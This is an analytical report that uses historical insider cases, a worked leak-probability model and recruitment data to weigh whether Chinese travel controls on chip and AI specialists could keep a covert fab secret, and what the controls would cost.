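Security at the institute hindered Tolkachev far more than any travel rule did. In December 1979 the library began keeping a person's building pass while he had a secret document on loan, so Tolkachev could no longer take documents home. He photographed them in the men's toilet instead, and the pictures were worse. Two months later the institute dropped the rule because the women who made up most of its staff complained that they could not go shopping at lunchtime.

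The institute later brought back the rule and added stricter controls on leaving the building. These measures reduced his output but did not stop it. After an investigation in 1983, he passed on only handwritten notes and a few films from miniature cameras, but this was still enough for the CIA to keep meeting him.

With a 40 percent secrecy bonus, Tolkachev earned about 350 rubles a month at the institute, almost three times the average Soviet salary. But he hated the regime. His wife's mother was executed in 1938, and his wife's father spent years in a labour camp. Tolkachev told the CIA that this was a key reason he spied. If the people who vetted him knew this family history, they cleared him anyway. His wife also worked at the institute.

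The CIA offered to smuggle Tolkachev and his family out of the country. He refused because his wife had said she could never leave Moscow and his son did not want to leave his friends for good. An exit ban would have made little difference to Tolkachev.

Soviet controls may not have caught Tolkachev either. News reports at the time said that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, had betrayed him. Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev in 1986.

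Keeping Tolkachev in Moscow made the CIA's work harder. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the West in the early 1960s, travelled abroad with Soviet delegations and held all his important meetings on those trips. To meet Tolkachev, CIA officers sometimes had to disguise themselves as Russian workers or jump from a slow-moving car, leaving a pop-up dummy in the passenger seat. An agency with fewer resources in Moscow might not have been able to run him.

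### Mordechai Vanunu, who left and then spoke

Mordechai Vanunu became a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona in 1977. He worked in the unit that separated plutonium and lost his job in a round of layoffs in 1985, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*. Before leaving, he secretly took 57 photographs inside the site.

The Independent recounts that he then travelled through Nepal, Burma and Thailand to Australia with two undeveloped films in his backpack. Peter Hounam, a reporter for The Sunday Times in London, flew out to meet him. Hounam writes in *Mordechai Vanunu* that the technician had seen the plant making cores for nuclear weapons and chemicals for fusion bombs. The Sunday Times published the story on 5 October 1986.

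Vanunu's case is the best argument for travel controls, because he took his evidence abroad and told his story there. He seems to have left without a fixed plan. If Israel had made him ask permission for each trip, as Taiwan requires of former holders of military secrets, he might have stayed home and never found a reporter.

A search at the plant's gate might have worked even better, because it could have kept Vanunu from leaving with photographs. He could still have described the plant from memory, but the photographs made his account much harder for Israel to dismiss.

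Israel imposed its travel ban on Vanunu after he had already revealed the secret. Its agents abducted him before the newspaper published his story, and he spent 18 years in prison. When he was released, the government took his passport and barred him from leaving the country. Sheffer's *Vanunu travel ban extended* reports that the interior minister renewed the ban in 2005 because Vanunu "still knows too much."

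The High Court upheld the restrictions in December 2013. Vanunu and his lawyers argued that what he knew was public and about 30 years out of date, according to Amnesty International (2014). By then the ban probably did more to punish him and warn others than to protect secrets, though he may not have revealed everything he knew.

### Shahram Amiri, who may have talked before he travelled

Shahram Amiri was a university researcher who worked for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, according to Fortune (2016). In 2009 he said he was going on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia, disappeared there and later turned up in the United States.

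Amiri said that American agents had abducted him. *Nuclear scientist in Iran executed for treason* (Kelkar, 2016) reports that US officials said they had offered him $5 million to cooperate and that he could go home whenever he liked. He returned to Iran in July 2010, and top officials welcomed him at the airport as a hero. Iran later tried him in secret for treason and executed him in 2016.

In the week he returned, US officials said he had been a CIA informant inside Iran for several years, Taipei Times reports. They said he had described how a university in Tehran became the secret headquarters of the country's nuclear efforts, and had been a source for an American intelligence assessment published in 2007.

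If this is true, stopping the pilgrimage would have kept Amiri in Iran but would have come years too late to protect the secret. The account is not very reliable, though, because the officials had reason to make an embarrassing episode look like a success. The Associated Press (2010) reported the same week that it was unclear what information he had given, if any. Iran's secret trial doesn't settle the matter either.

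The case also shows how relatives can bring someone back. US officials suggested that Amiri returned because he missed his family or feared for them. But by then he had been away for a year, long enough to tell the Americans whatever he was willing to.

| Insider | What he knew | Could he travel? | How the information got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkachev | Soviet radar and weapons designs | No foreign trips reported | Documents and notes handed over in Moscow |
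| Vanunu | Israel's plutonium plant and weapons work | Yes, after losing his job | Photographs and interviews abroad |
| Amiri | Parts of Iran's nuclear program | Yes, at least on pilgrimage | From inside Iran, according to US officials |

### The programs nobody hears about

The staff of Factory 221 seem to have kept quiet for a long time. The authorities closed the base in the 1980s, and its veterans were told to take their secrets to the grave, according to The World of Chinese's *Factory 221* (2015). Yin describes accidental slips but no defector. Workers began to talk openly after the government announced the base's history and started to promote it. Former staff gave photographs and personal belongings to the site's museum, which received about 346,000 visits in 2025.

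Their silence could not hide the base, because the Soviet Union had known its location from the start. Silence probably did more to protect the details of the work, which foreigners could not see from the air or learn from Soviet experts who had left before it was finished.

A few famous cases can't show how often such controls fail. Outsiders can't study a program that stays hidden and whose workers never talk, so the known cases over-represent failures.

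Undetected spies are missing from the public record too. If nobody had betrayed Tolkachev, the KGB might never have discovered him, and his institute might now look like an example of good security. Intelligence agencies also choose which of their old cases to publish. The known cases are useful for seeing how information gets out, but much less useful for estimating how likely a leak is.

### What has changed since the old programs

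The older controls covered nearly everyone at a site or, in the Soviet case, the whole country, whereas China's current controls on AI specialists apply to selected individuals in a society where most people can travel. Because of this and other differences, methods that worked in Qinghai may not work at a chip factory.

| | China's bomb program | Soviet secret work | Chinese AI and chip specialists now |
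|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone at a remote base, including families who moved there | Staff of closed cities and institutes, and many former staff | Selected AI specialists and some executives' relatives; much less known for chip engineers |
| General freedom to travel | Almost none for anyone | Exit permission needed by everyone | Most citizens can travel |
| Pay and status | Modest pay and hard conditions, with honour mostly later | Good pay for Tolkachev, plus a secrecy bonus | High pay for sought-after skills, including large bonuses for some returnees |
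| Workers' foreign ties | A few senior scientists trained abroad | Rare, apart from relatives abroad | Some have studied, worked or published abroad |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Soviet help at first, then very little | Low | High for advanced chipmaking, though China is building its own machines |

Foreign suppliers can learn a lot about a secret site. When the Soviet experts left China, they took blueprints and their knowledge of what the Chinese were trying to build. Foreign engineers who have serviced machines in Chinese chip plants know the people who run them, and a new covert fab would probably need to recruit some of those people.

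The main difference is that today's specialists could work openly and travel abroad before officials imposed controls. Most of the workers who went to Qinghai around 1960 had never been able to travel abroad, so they lost little in that respect. An AI engineer in 2026 may have published under her own name, attended conferences in several countries and turned down a job in Singapore before an official told her to ask permission for a holiday.

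Some leading nuclear scientists had also built careers abroad. Wang Ganchang, a physicist at the Qinghai base, had studied in Berlin. He worked at the base under a false name for many years, much as ASML veterans now do in Shenzhen. Guo Yonghuai and Deng Jiaxian, also well-known scientists at the base, had studied in the United States. But they were a few among thousands of workers, and after they returned, hardly anyone around them could travel either.

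Today, an engineer selected for travel restrictions notices them whenever her neighbours fly to Thailand for the new year. Her former colleagues abroad may also notice the restrictions when she stops coming to conferences or answering their messages.

An engineer who used to work at ASML also has contacts that an earlier generation of workers in secret programs lacked. She already knows people in the Netherlands and may still have their phone numbers, whereas Tolkachev spent hours walking around Moscow looking for a car with diplomatic plates.

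## Could such controls keep the workforce of a secret fab silent?

Travel controls could delay the exposure of a covert fab, but on their own they probably couldn't keep thousands of people silent for years. They mainly affect insiders who want to go abroad, but an insider can contact outsiders without leaving her home city. Their effect therefore depends on how much of the risk of a leak involves travel, which nobody has measured, and on how well the state watches the people who stay.

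### Seven leak channels

Knowledge can get out of a fab through emigration, trips abroad, contact with foreigners in China, online contact, relatives, suppliers' staff and former staff. The grades in the table show how far each control would close each channel. They are judgements based on how the rules work, since nobody has published data on the rules' effect.

| Leak channel | Travel reporting | Travel approval | Passport custody | Exit ban | Monitoring at work |
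|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | Barely | Partly | Mostly | Almost fully | No |
| Trips abroad | Barely | Partly | Mostly | Almost fully | No |
| Foreigners in China | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Online contact | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Relatives | Only if the rule covers them | Only if the rule covers them | Only if the rule covers them | Only those it names | No |
| Suppliers' staff | Only if their employer joins in | Only if their employer joins in | Only if their employer joins in | Only those it names | On site only |
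| Former staff | During the secrecy period | During the secrecy period | During the secrecy period | Only those it names | No |

An exit ban closes the first two channels most effectively because border officers enforce it, but an authority must first decide whom to ban. Requiring approval for travel works only if officials refuse the right trips. The Soviet government, for example, sent Oleg Penkovsky on the trips where he met Western intelligence officers.

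Travel controls do not restrict what an engineer says to a foreigner at a trade fair in Shanghai. Workplace monitoring might catch her copying a file or calling a foreign number from her desk, but it would not pick up what she says over dinner.

Online contact is dangerous for an insider who wants to pass on documents. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that Chinese authorities watch internet traffic closely and flag unusual patterns, and that online anonymity was already getting difficult in 2010. Such monitoring does less to stop an engineer from mentioning, in an ordinary message to an old colleague in Veldhoven, that she has moved to a city with no known chip plant.

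Relatives are hard to cover because there are so many of them. The rule The Business Times describes applies to the spouses and children of certain executives, so their parents, siblings and cousins can still travel. If each of 3,000 fab workers had ten close relatives, officials would need to control 30,000 more people, many of whom would wonder why they were restricted.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these channels add up. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real fab.

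Suppose 3,000 people know enough to expose a covert fab, and the state wants to hide it for five years. Suppose also that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making a *usable disclosure*, one that reaches a foreign government and gives it enough information to start looking in the right place. A remark to a neighbour counts only if it meets both conditions.

A secret fab with 3,000 workers accumulates 15,000 person-years over five years. If each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the fab in any given year, the expected number of disclosures is 1.5. If disclosures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%, so the fab would probably be exposed.

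Now suppose that 40% of the risk comes from travel and that controls block 90% of that part, removing 36% of the total risk. The expected number of disclosures falls to 0.96, and the chance of at least one falls to 62%. Blocking every leak through travel would lower that chance only to 59%.

The state could easily lose this gain, for example if resentment made people a little more willing to talk. A 56% rise in the remaining risk would bring the expected number of disclosures back to 1.5. Managers would have no way to notice the change, because it amounts to about half a disclosure in five years across the whole workforce.

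| Assumptions | Expected disclosures in five years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No travel controls | 1.5 | 78% |
| 40% of risk runs through travel, 90% of it blocked | 0.96 | 62% |
| The same, but remaining risk rises 56% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 40% of risk runs through travel, all of it blocked | 0.9 | 59% |
| 80% of risk runs through travel, 90% of it blocked | 0.42 | 34% |
| No travel controls, but only 300 people know enough | 0.15 | 14% |

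The result depends most on how much of the risk of a leak comes from travel. If that share is 80% instead of 40%, the same controls reduce the chance of a leak to 34%, which a government might well think worthwhile. The known cases don't show what the share is, because Tolkachev passed on his secrets in Moscow, Vanunu told his story abroad, and accounts of Amiri differ.

The controls look better if the state only needs to delay a disclosure. The chance of one reaches one half after about 2.3 years without the controls and, under the original assumptions, after about 3.6 years with them. A state that needed only one more year of production might accept a lot of resentment to get it.

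Staff turnover makes a disclosure more likely. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the fab replaces them, former staff add 3,750 person-years over the five years. If they are as likely to talk as current staff, then without controls the chance of a disclosure rises from 78% to 85%.

To keep the chance below 5% over five years, the yearly rate for each of the 3,000 people would have to be under about 3.4 in a million. That is roughly 29 times lower than the rate in the example.

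### How often do insiders talk?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate such a rate. It examines whether a huge hoax, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. Grimes used three American secrets that later came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

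For each case, Grimes used the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure to calculate a minimum yearly rate of exposure per person. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by that time. The last column of the table applies his rates to the illustrative fab.

| Case | People | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person | Chance for 3,000 people over five years |
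|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 6% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 6% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 97% |

Even at the lowest rate, the risk of exposure is slightly above the 5% target. Grimes calculates that, at that rate, at most 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with a risk of 5% or less, and at most 1,257 could keep it for ten. But the estimated risk ranges from 6% to 97%, which is too wide to help decide whether a real fab could stay hidden.

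*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the formula for groups whose size changes over time. In the original version, the chance of exposure could fall again as conspirators died, even though a death cannot undo an earlier leak. The rates and limits given here assume a group of constant size, so the correction doesn't affect them.

His headcounts are a bigger problem. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff to keep the estimated rate low, although he thought far fewer people knew about the program. If only 3,000 people had known, the rate would be ten times higher, and the fab's chance of exposure would be 46% instead of 6%.

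Choosing only exposed secrets has the opposite effect. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so a sample of exposed ones may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his cautious headcounts make up for it. He may be right, but he can't show it without knowing how many secrets are still hidden.

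Hagen also objects that the three cases are too different to share a rate. Researchers published the Tuskegee study's results in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great risks to reveal PRISM. A Chinese fab would differ even more from all three, because an American insider can take a story to a newspaper at home, while a Chinese engineer who did the same would probably go to prison, and the newspaper would be unlikely to print the story.

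Hagen shows that one leak often isn't enough to expose a secret, contrary to Grimes's assumption. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also spoke up, but little changed until Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

This objection is weaker for a covert fab, because a foreign agency can act on less evidence than a newspaper needs to publish. An analyst who hears about a plant near a certain city can order satellite images the same week. She still has to tell the true rumour from the false ones, and she may struggle to convince other governments. The example counts only usable disclosures, which accounts for some of these difficulties, but nobody knows how many leaks would be usable.

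### Why leaks don't happen independently

Both calculations treat each leak as a separate accident. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses Grimes's formula, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events don't change the future risk.

In real workplaces, a single event can affect many workers at once. An unpaid bonus or a brutal manager can anger hundreds of people, and an arrest can frighten the same people into silence.

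Suppose a fab is equally likely to be well run, in which case nobody ever talks, or badly run, in which case people talk at twice the rate used in the example. The expected number of disclosures is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one is only 48%, because all the leaks come from badly run fabs. The 78% figure may therefore be too high even if the average rate is right.

A government building a secret fab would not know in advance how its workers would respond to such controls. It could watch for signs of trouble, such as resignations and complaints, but workers who are afraid to talk to foreigners may be just as afraid to complain.

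A reader commenting on the paper in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called its values "completely unsupportable." That is about right if they are used as a forecast for a real fab, but the arithmetic still helps show how reliable each person would have to be. A security chief who claims that 3,000 people will keep quiet for five years is claiming either that their discipline is nearly perfect or that very few of them know anything worth telling.

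### The Shenzhen laboratory as a test

The secret lithography laboratory in Shenzhen is the closest real test of such controls. Reuters reported that staff were working there, what they were building, and the secrecy rules meant to hide both.

Two people with knowledge of the project described it, and a third confirmed that Huawei helped coordinate the wider effort. They asked for anonymity because the project was confidential. The story named the city, though not the address, and gave the government's target date for working chips. The city alone would greatly narrow a search for a covert fab.

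This counts against the idea that strict rules inside a compound are enough to prevent leaks. It is weaker evidence about travel controls, because we don't know from the story who the sources were or where they spoke. If an engineer talked while visiting Singapore, refusing the trip might have prevented the leak, but it would not have stopped her from talking by phone from Shenzhen.

Someone in authority may even have wanted the story out, in which case the secrecy would not have failed. A Chinese prototype suggests that American export controls are failing, and Beijing might want Washington to think so. The story contains no evidence that the leak was deliberate.

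The Shenzhen case proves that such a project can leak, but defenders of strict controls can reply that one exposed laboratory can't show how often leaks happen, because programs that are still hidden aren't counted.

They can also point out that the leak came late. China began its drive for chip self-sufficiency about six years before the story, and the team finished the prototype in early 2025, months before Reuters published in December. If foreign governments learned about the project only then, it stayed secret until after the prototype was built. But foreign agencies may have known earlier and said nothing, so the story's date is only the latest the secret could have come out.

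Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that a secret often only has to last until the plan succeeds. This applies better to a laboratory than to a fab. Once the engineers know how to build the machine, they keep that knowledge even if a news story exposes the project. A covert fab has to keep making chips after it opens, so if a treaty partner discovers it in its first year, the state may lose most of the production it built the fab for.

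### How a state can close the channels at home

A state that wants to keep a fab secret has to reduce the number of people who know enough to reveal it, make them more afraid to talk, or catch those who talk. Travel controls do little to help with any of these.

Compartmentation reduces the number of people who could make a usable disclosure. If only 300 of the 3,000 people could make one, the chance of at least one disclosure in five years would fall from 78% to 14%, even without travel controls. In the example, passport custody could not lower the chance nearly as much.

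But a fab's workers know that they make chips and where the plant is. Managers could more easily hide from them that the state has not declared the plant to its treaty partners. A technician who thinks she works at an ordinary fab has no secret to sell, but she also has less reason to be careful and might mention the plant to anyone. A foreign agency that heard about it would notice that it was missing from the list of declared fabs. This kind of compartmentation would probably reduce deliberate leaks and increase careless ones.

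Fear for relatives can discourage deliberate leaks. An engineer whose husband and daughter need approval to leave China knows, without being threatened, that they would face the authorities if she talked abroad and stayed there. The same fear may discourage her from meeting a foreign official in China, which travel rules alone cannot do. But it has little effect on someone who doesn't expect to be caught or doesn't realise that she is revealing a secret.

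The CIA's losses in China are the best evidence that a state can cut off contact between foreign spies and their sources inside its borders. *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a New York Times story carried by the Irish Times, reports that China killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Including those imprisoned, the agency lost 18 to 20 sources. Three officials said the Chinese shot one source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

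Later accounts put the toll higher. Former officials told Foreign Policy that China had executed around 30 people, including some who were close to the sources. An engineer who heard this would have reason to fear for the people close to her as well as for herself.

The CIA's communications seem to have failed badly. The agency gave new sources a temporary online system that was supposed to be separate from the one trusted sources used. A technical error connected the two, so anyone who broke into the first could reach the second. *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022), by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, notes that CIA sources around the world used the network and that Iran reportedly also broke into it.

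American investigators also suspected a mole inside the CIA and carelessness by its officers. Some officers met their sources at a restaurant where Chinese agents had hidden microphones and the waiters worked for Chinese intelligence. The investigators disagreed about how much each cause mattered, but according to Foreign Policy they concluded that several had combined to destroy the network. Once the Chinese had identified one source, they could follow him to his meetings and find others.

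China found these people through surveillance, hacking and probably an informer. None of the suspected causes of their exposure involved travel. Several sources got out of the country once they were in danger, despite its border controls. The last CIA officer to meet sources in China reportedly gave large sums of cash to those who stayed behind, hoping it would help them flee.

The sources had also supplied much of their intelligence by then. According to The Irish Times, just before the losses began, the CIA understood the inner workings of the Chinese state better than it had for years, because it had recruited well-placed people in Beijing, some of them disillusioned with corruption. An equally well-placed source could have told the CIA about a covert fab long before Chinese security officers found him.

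### Has the CIA found new sources?

The CIA now recruits in public. In May 2025 it released two Mandarin-language videos inviting unhappy Chinese officials to contact it. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that they drew more than 5 million views on YouTube and X in their first day. China blocks both sites, so many of those viewers were probably outside China.

The message of the CIA's recruitment videos may also have put people off. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that the videos addressed real worries about life under one-party rule but did not appeal to many Chinese viewers. The Chinese government promised to crack down on infiltration by foreign forces.

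The CIA released another video in February 2026, for military officers. According to CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, it follows a fictional officer who watches political loyalists replace qualified colleagues. The video appeals to a sense of unfairness at work, which engineers can feel too.

In *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026), a CIA official said the earlier videos had led to new sources inside China and that "their wall isn't perfect." A month later, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that it was not known whether the videos had produced any recruits from the Communist Party or the armed forces.

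The CIA has also started to look beyond the Chinese government. In September 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, called Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for spying, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american*, which relays a New York Times report. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that the agency was bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. An engineer at a private chip firm is therefore more likely to meet a recruiter than she was a few years ago.

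China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, says that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years, according to Global Times' *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*. The article gives no names, dates or numbers. If the claim is true, it also means that some people in China were still working for the CIA long after the losses of 2010 to 2012.

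Both agencies have reason to exaggerate. The CIA wants potential recruits to believe that others have succeeded, and the ministry wants them to believe that it catches everyone. Their claims are also compatible, since the CIA can recruit new people while the ministry arrests earlier recruits.

To find a fab, the CIA needs only one well-placed person to respond to its recruitment videos. That could be someone who knows about the plant or an official who has seen its budget, and the official may never have been on the fab's own list of people to watch.

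### Could the controls reveal the fab?

The controls themselves might give a foreign agency a clue. If the authorities suddenly stop a group of chip specialists from travelling, an analyst could reasonably ask what the specialists are working on. But this clue is useful only if ordinary programs rarely have the same controls.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 sensitive technology programs, 20 are covert and the rest are lawful. If 90% of the covert programs and 30% of the lawful ones restrict their staff's travel, an analyst who looks for travel controls will find 18 covert programs and 294 lawful ones. Each of these 312 programs has about a 6% chance of being covert. That is about three times the 2% rate in the whole group, but an analyst who assumed that any program with travel controls was covert would still be wrong about 94% of the time.

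Travel controls become weaker evidence of a secret fab as more lawful programs adopt them. If only 5% of lawful programs restricted travel, finding controls would raise the chance of a secret fab to 27%. If 60% did, the chance would be just 3%, and if 90% did, finding controls would not change the analyst's estimate.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that China was extending its travel approval rules to private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The more companies the rules cover, the easier it would be for officials to give a harmless explanation for the controls at a covert fab. No source suggests that China extended the rules for this reason.

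The absence of controls would be more informative in this example. Only 2 of the 20 covert programs have no controls, compared with 686 lawful ones, so a program without them would have about a 0.3% chance of being covert. An analyst could use this to shorten her list of suspects. But if the builders of a covert fab expected her to reason this way, they could let engineers keep their passports and rely on compartmentation.

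Controls could also matter in combination with other evidence. Suppose the analyst also sees purchases of fab equipment near the same site, and such purchases are ten times as likely at a covert program as at a lawful one. The chance that the program is covert would then rise from 6% to about 38%. This assumes the two signs are independent, which they may not be, because a lawful military chip plant could easily have both.

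An unusual pattern of controls would reveal more than the fact that controls exist. If officials in an inland city with no declared fab began collecting passports from vacuum-pump technicians, few lawful programs would explain it. But even this could have an innocent cause, since Chinese authorities already hold the passports of some rare-earth technicians and kindergarten teachers.

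## What do the controls cost in recruitment, retention and morale?

Travel controls might keep a fab secret for longer, but they could leave the state with fewer of the engineers it needs to run the fab. Some people may turn down a job that comes with controls, and others may leave China before an agency restricts their travel. Chinese engineers abroad may stay there. Those who accept the controls may do worse work because they lose touch with foreign colleagues or resent their employer.

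Most warnings about these losses are predictions. In May 2026 The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's view that the curbs "risk undermining" Chinese AI firms' ability to recruit and retain talent. In September The Business Times carried Bloomberg's forecast of a "further chilling effect" on the industry. Both forecasts are reasonable, but they appeared in the stories that first reported the rules, before anyone could measure their effects. Neither story describes an engineer who turned down a job or resigned.

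### The rocket engineer who left anyway

One well-documented Chinese dispute over keeping a specialist comes from the space industry. Zhang Xiaoping joined the Xi'an Aerospace Propulsion Institute, part of a state-owned space group, in 1994. He resigned in March 2018 and left without permission when the institute tried to keep him, according to Ma (2018), in *Job-hopping rocket scientist sheds light on brain drain*. The space news site Go Taikonauts (2018) reports that he went to Landspace, a private rocket company.

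In May the institute took the case to the city's labour arbitrators. It argued that Zhang had held a classified post and had to spend two years in an unclassified one at the institute before he could leave. In its filing, the institute put his pay at 120,000 yuan a year (about $17,450) and his likely pay at the new firm at 1 million yuan.

In September, an article on the social network WeChat made public the filing, which called Zhang "irreplaceable" and linked his work to China's future moon missions. The institute apologised the same night (Zhao 2018, *Rocket institute admits to exaggerating facts about engineer who quit*). It said the employees handling the case had overstated his role because they were anxious to get him back. Liu Zhirang, head of the institute's parent academy, said the rocket programs would hardly suffer, since many senior researchers remained.

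A pay rise of more than 700% is enough to explain why Zhang left, and none of the reports quotes him complaining about secrecy rules. The pay figures come from a filing that the institute admitted was exaggerated in other respects, but even a much smaller rise would have been tempting. The case is therefore poor evidence that controls drive people away, but better evidence that a secrecy period doesn't hold someone determined to leave, because Zhang was working elsewhere while the institute was still asking for his return.

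Liu defended the attempt to keep the engineer, saying, "It costs a lot to cultivate talent" (Ma, 2018, *Rocket institute responds to brain drain worries*). But he also worried that state space institutes were becoming less attractive than private companies, and the public fight over the engineer's departure is unlikely to have helped.

### Two years without compensation

Xie Decheng (2021), a legal scholar at Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an, opens his article *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* with Zhang's case. He argues that the law treats people who leave secret posts unfairly, and compares them with people bound by non-compete agreements.

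Under a non-compete, an employee who knows trade secrets agrees not to join a rival for up to two years, and the employer pays compensation in return. If the contract sets no amount, courts award 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year. The post-employment secrecy period also limits where people can work. Xie writes that China's secrecy authority sets it at two to three years for core staff, one to two years for important staff and six months for general staff. He finds no mechanism for compensating staff for these restrictions.

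If two engineers leave the same state company, the one who knows trade secrets may receive two years of compensation while the one who knows state secrets receives none. An engineer who knows both kinds might be paid for two years and then remain restricted for a third year without compensation.

At Zhang's reported salary, the default rate for a non-compete would have given him 3,000 yuan a month, or 72,000 yuan over two years. Xie thinks that rate is arbitrary and would instead award the difference between the pay in the forbidden job and the pay in an ordinary job the person could still take. If Zhang could have earned 120,000 yuan a year elsewhere, he would have been due 880,000 yuan a year.

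Xie also objects that the employer has a conflict of interest. It grades its own staff, sets the length of each person's secrecy period and decides which jobs are off limits, so it has an incentive to choose a long period and a long list. The institute called Zhang an "important" secret-related person. If that was his legal grade, his two-year secrecy period was the maximum. The institute's exaggerated filing fits the same pattern, since an employer that wants someone back gains by overstating what he knows.

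It is not clear whether someone who disputes the period should sue the employer or the secrecy authority. Xie proposes an independent panel for each industry to settle such disputes, along with compensation and exemptions for some moves between state companies.

He wrote before the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law, but his criticism still largely applies because the revised law provides for compensation without setting an amount. He also writes that people who resign and join a new employer rarely keep to their secrecy pledges, though he gives no figures. If he is right, secrecy periods serve the state poorly too, because they put off conscientious recruits and fail to restrain the others.

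### Turning down a controlled job

An engineer who disliked such rules could once escape most of them by working for a private company. Lu, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, write in *征途在星辰大海* that many technical staff at private rocket firms came from the two big state space groups. Their checklist for investors in such firms covers secrecy periods. The state groups evidently lost many people to private firms, although better pay must explain much of the loss.

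When agencies extended travel-approval requirements to private AI firms, they closed part of this escape route. An engineer can still avoid the controls by doing less important work. At Alibaba, for example, she might prefer to keep improving shopping recommendations because she could lose the freedom to travel if she joined the team that trains the company's most capable model. This is only a guess about how people will behave, and such a choice would be hard to detect because she would still work for Alibaba and live in China.

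DeepSeek offers the nearest thing to a test, because the press reported its travel restrictions in March 2025 and two studies have tracked the people who write its papers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the names on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and used each person's listed institutions to reconstruct where they had worked or studied. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models, from December 2025 and April 2026.

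| | Study of April 2025 | Update of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 | 80 |
| Named on every paper | 31 | 31 |

DeepSeek's papers gained 133 new names in the year after the travel story, so the company evidently didn't struggle to recruit. The people in the last row were named on all seven papers, and so also on the first five. If the researchers counted the same way both times, all 31 members of the core team were still contributing in April 2026.

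That is good evidence against a collapse in recruitment or retention. It is weaker evidence against smaller losses, because DeepSeek had just become world famous and might have attracted even more people without the restrictions. Some of those who stayed may have wanted to leave but had no passport. A paper can also list people who have already left.

The data have other weaknesses. The author lists include data annotators and compliance staff as well as researchers. Some DeepSeek authors may have been confused with other people of the same name, since the 2025 study places some of them at a children's hospital in Boston and a pharmaceutical company. The two editions also give different median citation counts for the core team as of 2025, 501 in one and roughly 700 in the other, so their counts may not be exactly comparable.

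### Leaving before the list

Bloomberg predicted that engineers with global ambitions would have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Tom's Hardware agreed and added that these engineers would then develop their skills abroad instead of in China.

A 24-year-old engineer who is unsure whether she will ever want to work abroad can normally wait to decide. If she expects to be on a travel-restriction list by 30, she may lose that choice by waiting. The controls could therefore lead some people to leave who would otherwise have stayed for good.

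In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates, 15 would go abroad at once with or without controls, and another 25 want to keep the option open. Without controls, five of those 25 eventually leave, so China loses 20 people. With controls, none of the 25 can leave later, but some will leave early to be safe. If more than five do, China loses more people than it would have without controls, so a few extra early departures can be enough to defeat the controls' purpose.

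The figures on what graduates do predate the 2026 rule, and they instead show a growing share staying in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's analysis of people who presented work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Half had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nearly 70% of those with a first degree from a Chinese university had remained in the country, more than double the earlier share. About three-fifths had continued their studies there.

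China was thus getting much better at keeping young researchers before it extended travel-approval requirements to private AI firms. If retention falls in later years, the controls may be driving researchers away, though other changes, such as a new American visa policy, could also be the cause.

The strongest evidence that people are leaving because of the controls comes from the founders in Singapore who cited the curbs on relatives. There were only a handful of them, and a reporter found them because they had left. As founders, they also had business reasons to move and the money to do it. A junior chip engineer with a mortgage in Wuxi may dislike the rules just as much but stay.

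### Deciding not to come home

Chinese scientists in the United States used to be able to move home and leave again if they changed their minds. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent back but that "these might be one way journeys." In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Oxford doctoral student Alexander Yen also warns scientists that they may lose the freedom to leave. Both were commenting on the news, and neither offers data on returning scientists.

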